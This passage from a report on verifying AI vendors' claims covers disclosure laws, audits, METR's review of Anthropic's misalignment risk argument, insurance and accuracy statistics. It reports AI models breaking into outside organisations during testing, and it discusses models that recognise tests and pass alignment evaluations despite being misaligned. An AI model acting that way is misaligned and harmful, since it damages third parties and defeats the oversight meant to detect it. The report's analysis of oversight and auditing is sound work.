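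Some of the evidence is not in the card. Anthropic published a separate risk report, with redactions, in which it explains why it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk. Buyers cannot judge how much the redacted passages matter. After seeing unpublished examples, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Vendors don't publish other facts at all. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, which is of little use to a buyer worried about copyright claims.

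Vendors also revise cards after publication. Two days after releasing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts and changed its description of one set of safeguards. A buyer who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

### Why companies hold back

Wan and colleagues trace much of the secrecy to lawsuits and competition. Authors and publishers are suing several developers for training models on their work without permission, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Any data source a company names could become evidence in the next case. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although news outlets had widely reported such deals at other companies. Disclosing computing power can help competitors, who have a better idea of how to match a company if they know how much it spent on training and on which hardware.

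Publishing risk tests creates another legal problem, because if a test shows that a model can cause some harm, a victim can more easily argue that the company knew. Publishing the results of capability tests doesn't create this problem, and it helps sell the product. All thirteen companies also publish terms of use, which can even help a company defend itself in court.

Companies also argue that openness would help attackers, which is sometimes true but can serve as a general excuse. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point on that topic.

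These pressures do not fully explain the differences between companies. IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses is largely its own choice. That seems right for items that are easy to disclose, such as an organisation chart, but less convincing for training data, because a company that used pirated books would lose far more by saying so than a company that licensed everything.

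### What happened to two companies that disclosed incidents

Companies may also fear the consequences of admitting a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for more information. Its AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

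On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), however, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the act covers incidents that happened during testing.

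Another developer might conclude from this that saying nothing is safer. The usual reply is that hiding a problem costs more once it comes out, but whether hiding it costs more on average depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that admitting a fault would cost a company $10 million in lost sales and legal fees, and that getting caught hiding it would cost $50 million. Hiding it would cost less on average if the chance of exposure were below one in five.

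When a model breaks into another organisation's computers, the chance is probably well above that, because the victim has its own records and a strong reason to investigate. A bad score on an internal test has no victim, and perhaps a dozen employees know about it. So the reply is fairly convincing for incidents but weak for test results, which make up most of a system card.

The European case can't settle the question, because the Commission might well have been harsher if it had learned of the same breaches from someone else. Regulators can encourage companies to disclose breaches by treating those that come forward more leniently. Competition authorities already do this by reducing fines for price-fixing cartel members who confess.

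### What the law compels

Until recently companies could choose how much to say about safety. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have now made some disclosure compulsory. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also runs a voluntary disclosure scheme.

| | What the public sees | What only officials see | False statements | Maximum penalty |
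|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | The attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
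| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents involving the most capable models | Finable if the company misleads the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OECD reporting framework | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Nothing | No penalty | None |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five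 years.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks either, so a company that claims to have followed its framework now risks a penalty if it didn't. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, even if they turn out to be wrong.

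But a million-dollar penalty is trivial to a company with revenue in the billions, and the publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt it more. The law is also narrow. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how often a chatbot misquotes permit fees falls outside that definition. For such claims, a buyer has to rely on its contract and on ordinary laws against deceptive selling.

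New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's model but requires faster incident reporting and creates a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

European law is stricter with companies but, as Wan and colleagues point out, requires little public disclosure from developers. The main exception is a summary of training data, which every developer selling in Europe must publish, whether or not it has signed the code of practice. These summaries could improve the index's worst-scoring area. Developers that sign the code also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports, but only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the largest risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

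Under EU rules, the Commission can fine an AI developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Commission has had this power since August 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to answer the October requests carefully. The rule doesn't cover what developers tell buyers, so a company could exaggerate in an advertisement without breaking this rule.

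The OECD's framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. The standard questionnaire helps with one of the problems raised in the unravelling argument, because readers can see which questions a company skipped. But companies write the answers themselves, mostly as prose, and nobody checks them against the facts, so readers cannot easily tell whether a polished answer is true.

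### Do good vendors disclose, and do silent ones suffer?

Most of the leading developers leave more than half of the index's questions unanswered, although silence should be rare according to the unravelling argument. When nearly every company is silent, a buyer can't infer much from any one company's silence.

The prediction is more accurate in some areas. Twelve of the thirteen companies publish ability scores. Buyers want capable models and can compare them on shared tests, so a company that published no scores would seem to be hiding something. Training data is another example. IBM advertises its models by warning that some others were "trained on pirated data". As the theory predicts, a seller with clean data is publicising its sources and encouraging customers to be suspicious of companies that don't disclose theirs. So far few competitors have responded.

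There is little evidence that withholding information hurts a company's business much. Of the six companies the researchers scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025. By then, OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world. It might have sold even more if it had published more, but any penalty was too small to keep it from reaching that position. Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the largest American developers all ranked in the middle of the table. They suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no reward for a high one.

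The index doesn't show whether better vendors disclose more, because it doesn't measure product quality. New laws will make this harder to judge from documents alone. Anthropic says its compliance procedures cover both California's law and the European code, so some of the disclosure in its system card may be legally required rather than voluntary, and careless competitors will have to publish the same kinds of document. Finding out whether safer vendors are also more open would require testing their products without relying on what they publish.

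## Audits, certificates, ratings and insurance as checks on vendors' claims

Outsiders already examine some of what AI companies say about themselves, a practice known as third-party assurance. The checks a buyer is likely to meet differ in who carries them out, how much that party can see and who pays:

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Internal records, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | The vendor |
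| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Policies, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The vendor |
| Outside model evaluation | A nonprofit, a company or a government institute | Anything from the public product to internal documents and tools | Donors, taxpayers or the developer |
| Public safety rating | A research or campaign group | Mostly public documents, plus any survey answers | Usually donors |
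| Insurance | An insurer | The application, and whatever else the insurer insists on seeing | Whoever buys the policy |

### Security reports and management certificates

A small software company, like the one selling the city its chatbot, is most likely to have a SOC 2 report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, these reports can cover the security and availability of a company's systems, whether they process data properly, and how they protect confidential and personal information. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which are routine safeguards such as cancelling an employee's password on their last day. An accountant then tests the controls and writes an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is better evidence because it also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

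A clean Type 2 report would give the city fair grounds to think that the vendor looks after residents' messages, but almost none to think that the chatbot answers correctly. An accountant could properly pass a vendor whose chatbot misquotes half the city's fees, because the audit doesn't cover the chatbot's answers. Many reports also leave out the vendor's suppliers, so the audit may not cover the large AI developer that processes every resident's question.

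ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. An organisation that wants a certificate must have an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess risks and effects on the public, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body reads the paperwork and checks that staff follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

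The standard sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list anything a model must refuse to do. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks that it has a sensible process for deciding. One certified vendor could therefore sell a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, and another could sell one that is wrong 20% of the time.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced Claude's break-ins during testing to a misconfiguration that had left the models connected to the open internet. The certificate may still have been accurate, since a company can have good procedures for managing AI and still miss a badly configured test. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence of how Claude would behave was misreading it, because the auditors had not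 examined that.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Checking a claim about a model's behaviour requires people who study models. The fullest public example concerns Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

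Anthropic's argument that the risk was low has roughly these parts:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means being able to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment it already knows about would cause little harm on average.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations would cause little harm on average.
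5. If a model did try to do something catastrophic, safeguards would be likely to limit the harm, though only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were both hidden and pervasive.

Anthropic supports the third part with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It describes hidden, pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence, and as "very unlikely" overall. Reaching the stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines are fairly independent, but less so if one problem could undermine several of them. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass the alignment tests despite being misaligned. If earlier models did the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic lists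 undetected test awareness among the limitations of its argument.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, using Anthropic's internal version of it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

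This difference affects how long the reassurance will last. If a model is safe because its developer has trained it well and watches it closely, the next model may be safe for the same reasons, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as models improve. A buyer who saw only that both parties had written "low" would miss this difference.

The reviewers were harsher about the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. By Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, even a correct answer is weak grounds for trust if it would have been just as reassuring about a more dangerous model.

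The reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring fell because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. A member of the public who carefully read all 186 pages would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of noticing the mistake. The examples did not change the reviewers' overall rating, but they changed how much of it the reviewers credited to Anthropic's precautions.

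Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could not catch anything that Anthropic had also left out of that report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed any or all of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. It is a good sign that such a critical review was published, but readers might not have heard about one that Anthropic had blocked.

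METR's evaluation was out of date in one respect when METR published it on 20 October. It covered models as they stood in July, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in between. An outside evaluation describes one version of a model with one set of safeguards, so a city whose vendor switches models can't apply the result to the new model.

### More access, on the company's terms

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The evaluators can see material that Anthropic otherwise withholds for security or commercial reasons, and can publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could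 still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR published the first results in November. They concern automated research, which might speed up AI development so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But after seeing extensive private data, they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

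The public has to take METR's word for most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and list, in general terms, what it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which is better than an unexplained gap. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

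Outside review has had some visible effects. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers could compare them.

Preparing for a check can also reveal problems before it begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The chemical companies that cut their pollution before anyone had read the figures were responding to a similar pressure.

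Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

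The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a release. The point about bias is less clear. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, which a biased reviewer would have been unlikely to do. But it also endorsed the rating of "low" in both its autumn reviews, as either a biased or an honest reviewer would have done if the risk really was low. Working with several developers should make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

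In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic problem that there may not yet be much to audit. An accountant can check a balance sheet because accounting rules define a correct one. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra values outside verification but thinks the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement.

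That conflicts with Anthropic's case for showing the evidence to evaluators and only the conclusions to everyone else. Publishing some details of a company's research would help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. It would also help them take the company's customers, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a redaction.

### Public safety ratings

Few buyers will read METR's reviews, but a letter grade takes much less time. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute's staff collect evidence about each company, mostly from public documents, and send the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including its risk assessments, its safety framework and the harm its current products cause.

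In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Five others, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than people.

The index has an advantage over a SOC 2 report, because the companies don't pay for their grades and can't keep a bad one private. But the institute has a public position on how fast AI should develop, and that could influence which questions it asks. Outside graders reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the institute also picks them.

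A bigger limitation is that the graders can see very little. A secretive company can look worse than it is if it doesn't explain its silence. METR's experience suggests that limited access can also make a company look better than it is, as the public evidence did for Anthropic's monitoring. So a buyer can't correct for the missing information by raising or lowering every grade by the same amount.

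The grades also apply to companies, while the city is buying a product. The city could use a C+ for the developer to help judge whether that company is likely to act responsibly when it finds a fault. But the grade wouldn't help the city assess the small vendor, which the index doesn't grade, or predict how the chatbot will answer residents. The transparency index has the same limitation.

### A case of allegedly fabricated audits

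All these checks depend on someone actually carrying them out. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, of selling audits that involved almost no real checking. Delve had promised that its software would get a company through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of the usual months.

In its exposé *Delve*, a group calling itself DeepDelver alleged that the company Delve gave customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. Delve allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions and sent the reports to firms that signed them without properly examining them. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the group had worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet, and that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. The reports shared a typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake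 compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

Delve disputed the allegations and said that the reports were alike because the industry uses standard templates. That could explain the similar wording, since two honest reports on similar small companies would share a good deal of it, and identical paragraphs don't prove that nobody tested the controls. But templates wouldn't explain the more serious accusations, that board meetings were invented and that conclusions were written before an auditor had looked at anything. Similar wording can't prove or disprove those accusations.

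Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, soon cut ties with it, and customers filed a class action. Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says the company "imploded". Several customers, including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, said they were moving to rival services. All three sell AI products, and their own customers may have relied on the reports when buying them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the reports were flawed, the companies that relied on them might be the ones facing liability.

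An individual buyer would have struggled to notice anything, because a single report might have looked normal. The pattern emerged only when somebody compared hundreds of them. SOC 2 reports are confidential and shared with few readers, so hardly anyone outside Delve could have made that comparison.

The incentives would have been poor even if everyone involved had been honest. The vendor wants to pass quickly and cheaply so it can close a sale, and the auditor wants repeat business from the vendor. The buyer, who would suffer from a bad audit, isn't the auditor's client. Prices give some idea of the pressure. Delve reportedly cut its charge from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certification and a security test, and compliancehub.wiki argues that nobody could carry out a legitimate audit at that price.

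The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to payment alone. Nothing in the design is specific to factories, and a group of large AI buyers could copy it by paying into a common fund and assigning auditors to vendors.

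False certificates also reduce the value of honest ones. Suppose that 80% of vendors have good security, and that an honest audit passes 95% of the good vendors and 20% of the bad ones. A buyer who sees a pass can then be 95% sure that the vendor is good. If half of all audits are rubber stamps that pass everybody, and the buyer can't tell which half, a pass makes the buyer only 87% sure. If every audit is a rubber stamp, the buyer is 80% sure, the same as before seeing the pass. Honest auditors lose business because their reports cost more and buyers trust them no more than the cheap ones.

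### What insurers could add

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a vendor, so it has a reason to be accurate that few auditors share. To set a price, it estimates how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then adds a margin for its costs, its profit and its own uncertainty. If vendor A has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and vendor B has a 5% chance of causing the same loss, their expected annual losses are $20,000 and $100,000. If the insurer adds a 50% margin, A would pay $30,000 a year for cover and B would pay $150,000. A city choosing between the vendors could learn from those prices which one the insurer thought safer, without reading either vendor's system card.

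But the insurer has to be able to tell A from B. If it can't, and the two kinds of vendor are equally common, it must charge both $90,000. A may then decide to go without insurance, leaving the insurer with customers like B. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. To reduce it, insurers ask for test results, security reports and a history of past claims, so the accuracy of their prices depends partly on the other checks. They also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A deductible helps because the customer still pays the first part of any loss.

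AI makes insurance harder to price. Insurers price car insurance using decades of accident data, but a new AI model may be on sale for only a few months before it is replaced. Losses could also come all at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims and will very rarely see more than twenty. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault in it would hit them together, the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Some insurers would rather not cover these risks, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

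A premium also reflects only the losses that lead to an insurance claim. If the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she doesn't qualify for rent assistance, she may never find out, in which case the insurer pays nothing. A vendor could cause a lot of such harm and still pay a low premium.

There is little real experience of AI insurance to study, so researchers have tried simulating it. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026), Yuan, Wei and colleagues built an artificial market of 300 companies in 11 industries, with four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. A small language model decided for each company whether to buy AI and whether to insure it. To generate losses, the researchers had an AI agent carry out office tasks such as drafting emails and clearing out files, checked its work automatically, and used fixed rules to convert its failures into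 sums of money. They ran the market for 300 simulated days with insurance and again without it, and repeated the comparison three times.

By the end of the runs, 84.4% of companies were using AI when insurance was available, compared with 75.0% when it wasn't. Across the three pairs of runs, there were 4 bankruptcies with insurance and 13 without. Companies with access to insurance also stayed with their vendors longer.

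The simulation does show that the argument for sharing losses is coherent. If fear of a ruinous loss keeps companies from buying AI, sharing the losses can lead more of them to buy it and keep more of them solvent. The size of the effect means little, because it depends on the researchers' rules for pricing failures and on a language model's predictions of how a manager would behave. With only three repetitions, chance could also account for much of the difference between counts as small as 4 and 13.

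The study by Yuan and colleagues can't show whether insurance would reward safer vendors. It held constant adverse selection and moral hazard, the two problems that would largely decide this in a real market, and the researchers set each vendor's level of risk. More companies used AI in the insured market, even though it was just as likely to fail as AI in the uninsured one, because someone else would pay for part of the damage. That is a sensible reason to buy a product but not a reason to trust it.

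## How a business examines an AI vendor before buying

Suppose a company that manages 6,000 rented flats wants the same chatbot as the city, to answer tenants' questions about repairs, deposits and notice periods. Because it hasn't paid yet, it can ask questions, read documents, try the chatbot and bargain over the contract. But it can't make anyone open their records, and no evaluator will review the product for it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, divides an AI purchase into seven phases, starting with defining the problem and continuing after the sale with monitoring.

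### Deciding how much to check

Before it contacts any vendor, a company needs to decide how much harm a wrong answer could do. A property manager's chatbot needs hardly any checking if it only gives the office's opening hours. If it tells tenants how much notice to give, a mistake could cost one of them a month's rent, so the company might test that use thoroughly. If it decides whether a smell of gas is urgent, a mistake could kill someone, so the company might ban that use.

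At this stage the vendor supplies little beyond a sales pitch, which the company's own managers have to judge. ISACA advises them to bring in legal, privacy and audit staff early. It also suggests stating the goal as a result, such as answering tenants 20% faster, because a company that lets the vendor define the problem will get whatever solution suits the vendor.

A risk rating can go out of date. If the vendor later adds a feature that lets the chatbot approve repairs, the product becomes riskier, but nobody may think to rate it again. Sometimes there is no rating because the AI arrives inside software the company already uses. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), a workshop summary by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that this happens regularly, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge and often with nothing in the contract to cover it.

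### Questions and documents

The company then sends vendors a questionnaire. A vendor's sales or security staff usually write the answers, and the company's security team, and perhaps a lawyer, reads them. ISACA recommends also asking for a "transparency pack" with training data sources, test results and a list of the other firms the product depends on. The vendor may attach a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, which cover its procedures rather than its chatbot's answers.

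Many questions are too easy for a vendor to answer. Any vendor can say yes to "Do you test for accuracy?" A buyer learns more by asking how many test questions the vendor tried on the current version of the chatbot, who wrote them, who marked the answers and how many the chatbot got wrong. A vendor that has done this testing can reply in two lines, and the buyer can compare replies from different vendors.

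A buyer that copies questions from a template may also ask for something that doesn't suit the product. One of ISACA's sample requirements is that each decision come with a "SHAP-based explanation". SHAP estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. That makes sense for software that scores loan applications, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot that writes paragraphs. A vendor may agree to the requirement anyway to win the sale.

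The document review often fails because the buyer has nobody who can do it. According to techUK, buyers rarely ask for model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't yet know how to interpret them. The property company's security team could probably judge a SOC 2 report, but the company may have nobody who can tell whether a score on a reasoning test is relevant to tenancy questions.

### When the vendor doesn't know either

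The vendor can't answer some questions either. If the property company asks what data trained the model, a small software firm can only pass on the developer's description, which may be as vague as Anthropic's "proprietary mix". If it asks whether the training data included the questions in a published test, the vendor can't find out, because none of the thirteen developers in the transparency index disclosed enough to tell. More than two firms may also be involved. IT Brief Australia cites a study by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search in which 74% of organisations' AI environments drew data from outside sources.

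ISACA calls it a "red flag" when a vendor can't explain how its AI works. That seems too blunt for a vendor that builds on someone else's model. "We don't know, because the developer doesn't publish it" is an honest answer and may be the only true one. If buyers penalize it, vendors will learn to give confident explanations they can't support.

A fairer rule would depend on what the vendor could reasonably know. The vendor should know which model and version it uses, what instructions and documents it adds, how the finished chatbot performed in the vendor's own trials, and how much warning the developer gives before withdrawing a model. Not knowing these things is a bad sign. ISACA suggests asking for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data sources and algorithms inside a product. The buyer can use the list to see whom else to ask, although a large developer has little reason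 to answer a property company that isn't its customer.

The missing information matters more for some risks than others. The company can measure how often the chatbot is right without knowing anything about its training. But it can't test whether someone has a copyright claim over the training data, or what the developer does with tenants' messages, so it has to rely on the contract for those.

### What the buyer's own test can show

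A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence because the vendor chose the examples. ISACA tells buyers to test the system with their own examples, including awkward ones, and to try to make it fail. Suppose the property company takes 200 questions that tenants asked last year, has its lettings staff agree on the right answers, and finds that the chatbot gets 180 right.

That is 90%, but a different 200 questions would have given a slightly different score. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The standard formula is

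0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200),

which gives roughly 86% to 94%. If the vendor advertised 93%, the test is consistent with its claim. If it advertised 97%, the company has good reason to ask questions. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many test questions.

The formula's intervals are slightly too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the chatbot gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 questions were enough to prove that the chatbot is always right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 84% to 100%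 in that case and about 85% to 93% for 180 correct answers out of 200.

Suppose one vendor's chatbot answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly and a rival's answers 170. If the two chatbots faced different questions, the 95% confidence interval for the first one's five-point lead would run from about −1 to 11 points, so luck could explain the lead. The company can make a more precise comparison, at no extra cost, by giving every vendor the same questions and looking at those that only one chatbot got right. If the first chatbot alone was right on 14 and the rival alone on 4, the interval shrinks to about 1 to 9 points, and the lead is probably real.

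These intervals account for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for flaws in the test's design. Ten questions about the same lease are less informative than ten about different leases, because one odd clause could cause the chatbot to fail every time. Questions that staff make up also tend to be tidier than those tenants type on a phone. A vendor's published scores call for the same caution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Buyers usually want to know the latter. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider range.

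Marking answers takes time, so many testers have another AI model do it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating those marks as if people had given them, because AI graders have biases, including a preference for long or confident answers. The remedy is to have people mark a small sample and use their marks to correct the AI grader's results. Suppose an AI grader marks 2,000 of the chatbot's answers and passes 94%. Staff then mark another 100 answers and pass 91, while the grader passes 95 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate is about four points too high, so the corrected estimate is 90%, with an interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Without the correction, the interval would have been 93% to 95%, which looks more precise but is probably wrong.

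A buyer may not see any uncertainty interval. Arawjo found that almost none of the tools people use for small tests show uncertainty, and cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

The company needs a different calculation for dangerous mistakes, where it hopes to see no failures. If a chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, passing every test is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

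| Failure rate to rule out | Answers needed with no failures | Marking time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15,000 hours |

A single failure raises the number of answers needed by more than half. Even a chatbot that fails once in 200 answers, half the rate the 1-in-100 standard allows, would get through 300 answers without a failure only about 22% of the time.

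### The error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised

The last row of the table resembles a claim made by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' conditions from their medical records. The company announced that it had generated more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and that it guaranteed this rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination is a statement that an AI model makes up or gets wrong but presents as fact.

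The company's advertising also gave a far lower rate, under 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over that claim. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), describes the company's accuracy figures as "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive to hospitals. At least four Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the software.

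The two rates differ by a factor of 100. The 2023 announcement also wrote the rate as "<.001", which means fewer than 1 in 1,000 as a proportion but fewer than 1 in 100,000 as a percentage, the same factor of 100. That may be a coincidence, but buyers have good reason to ask how many outputs the vendor checked and how many errors it found.

To support a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed 299,572 summaries in a row with no severe hallucination. By the time of the settlement, it reported having produced more than 5.4 million, of which fewer than 54 would have contained a severe error at the advertised rate. But only summaries that someone had carefully compared with the patient's record count as evidence for that rate.

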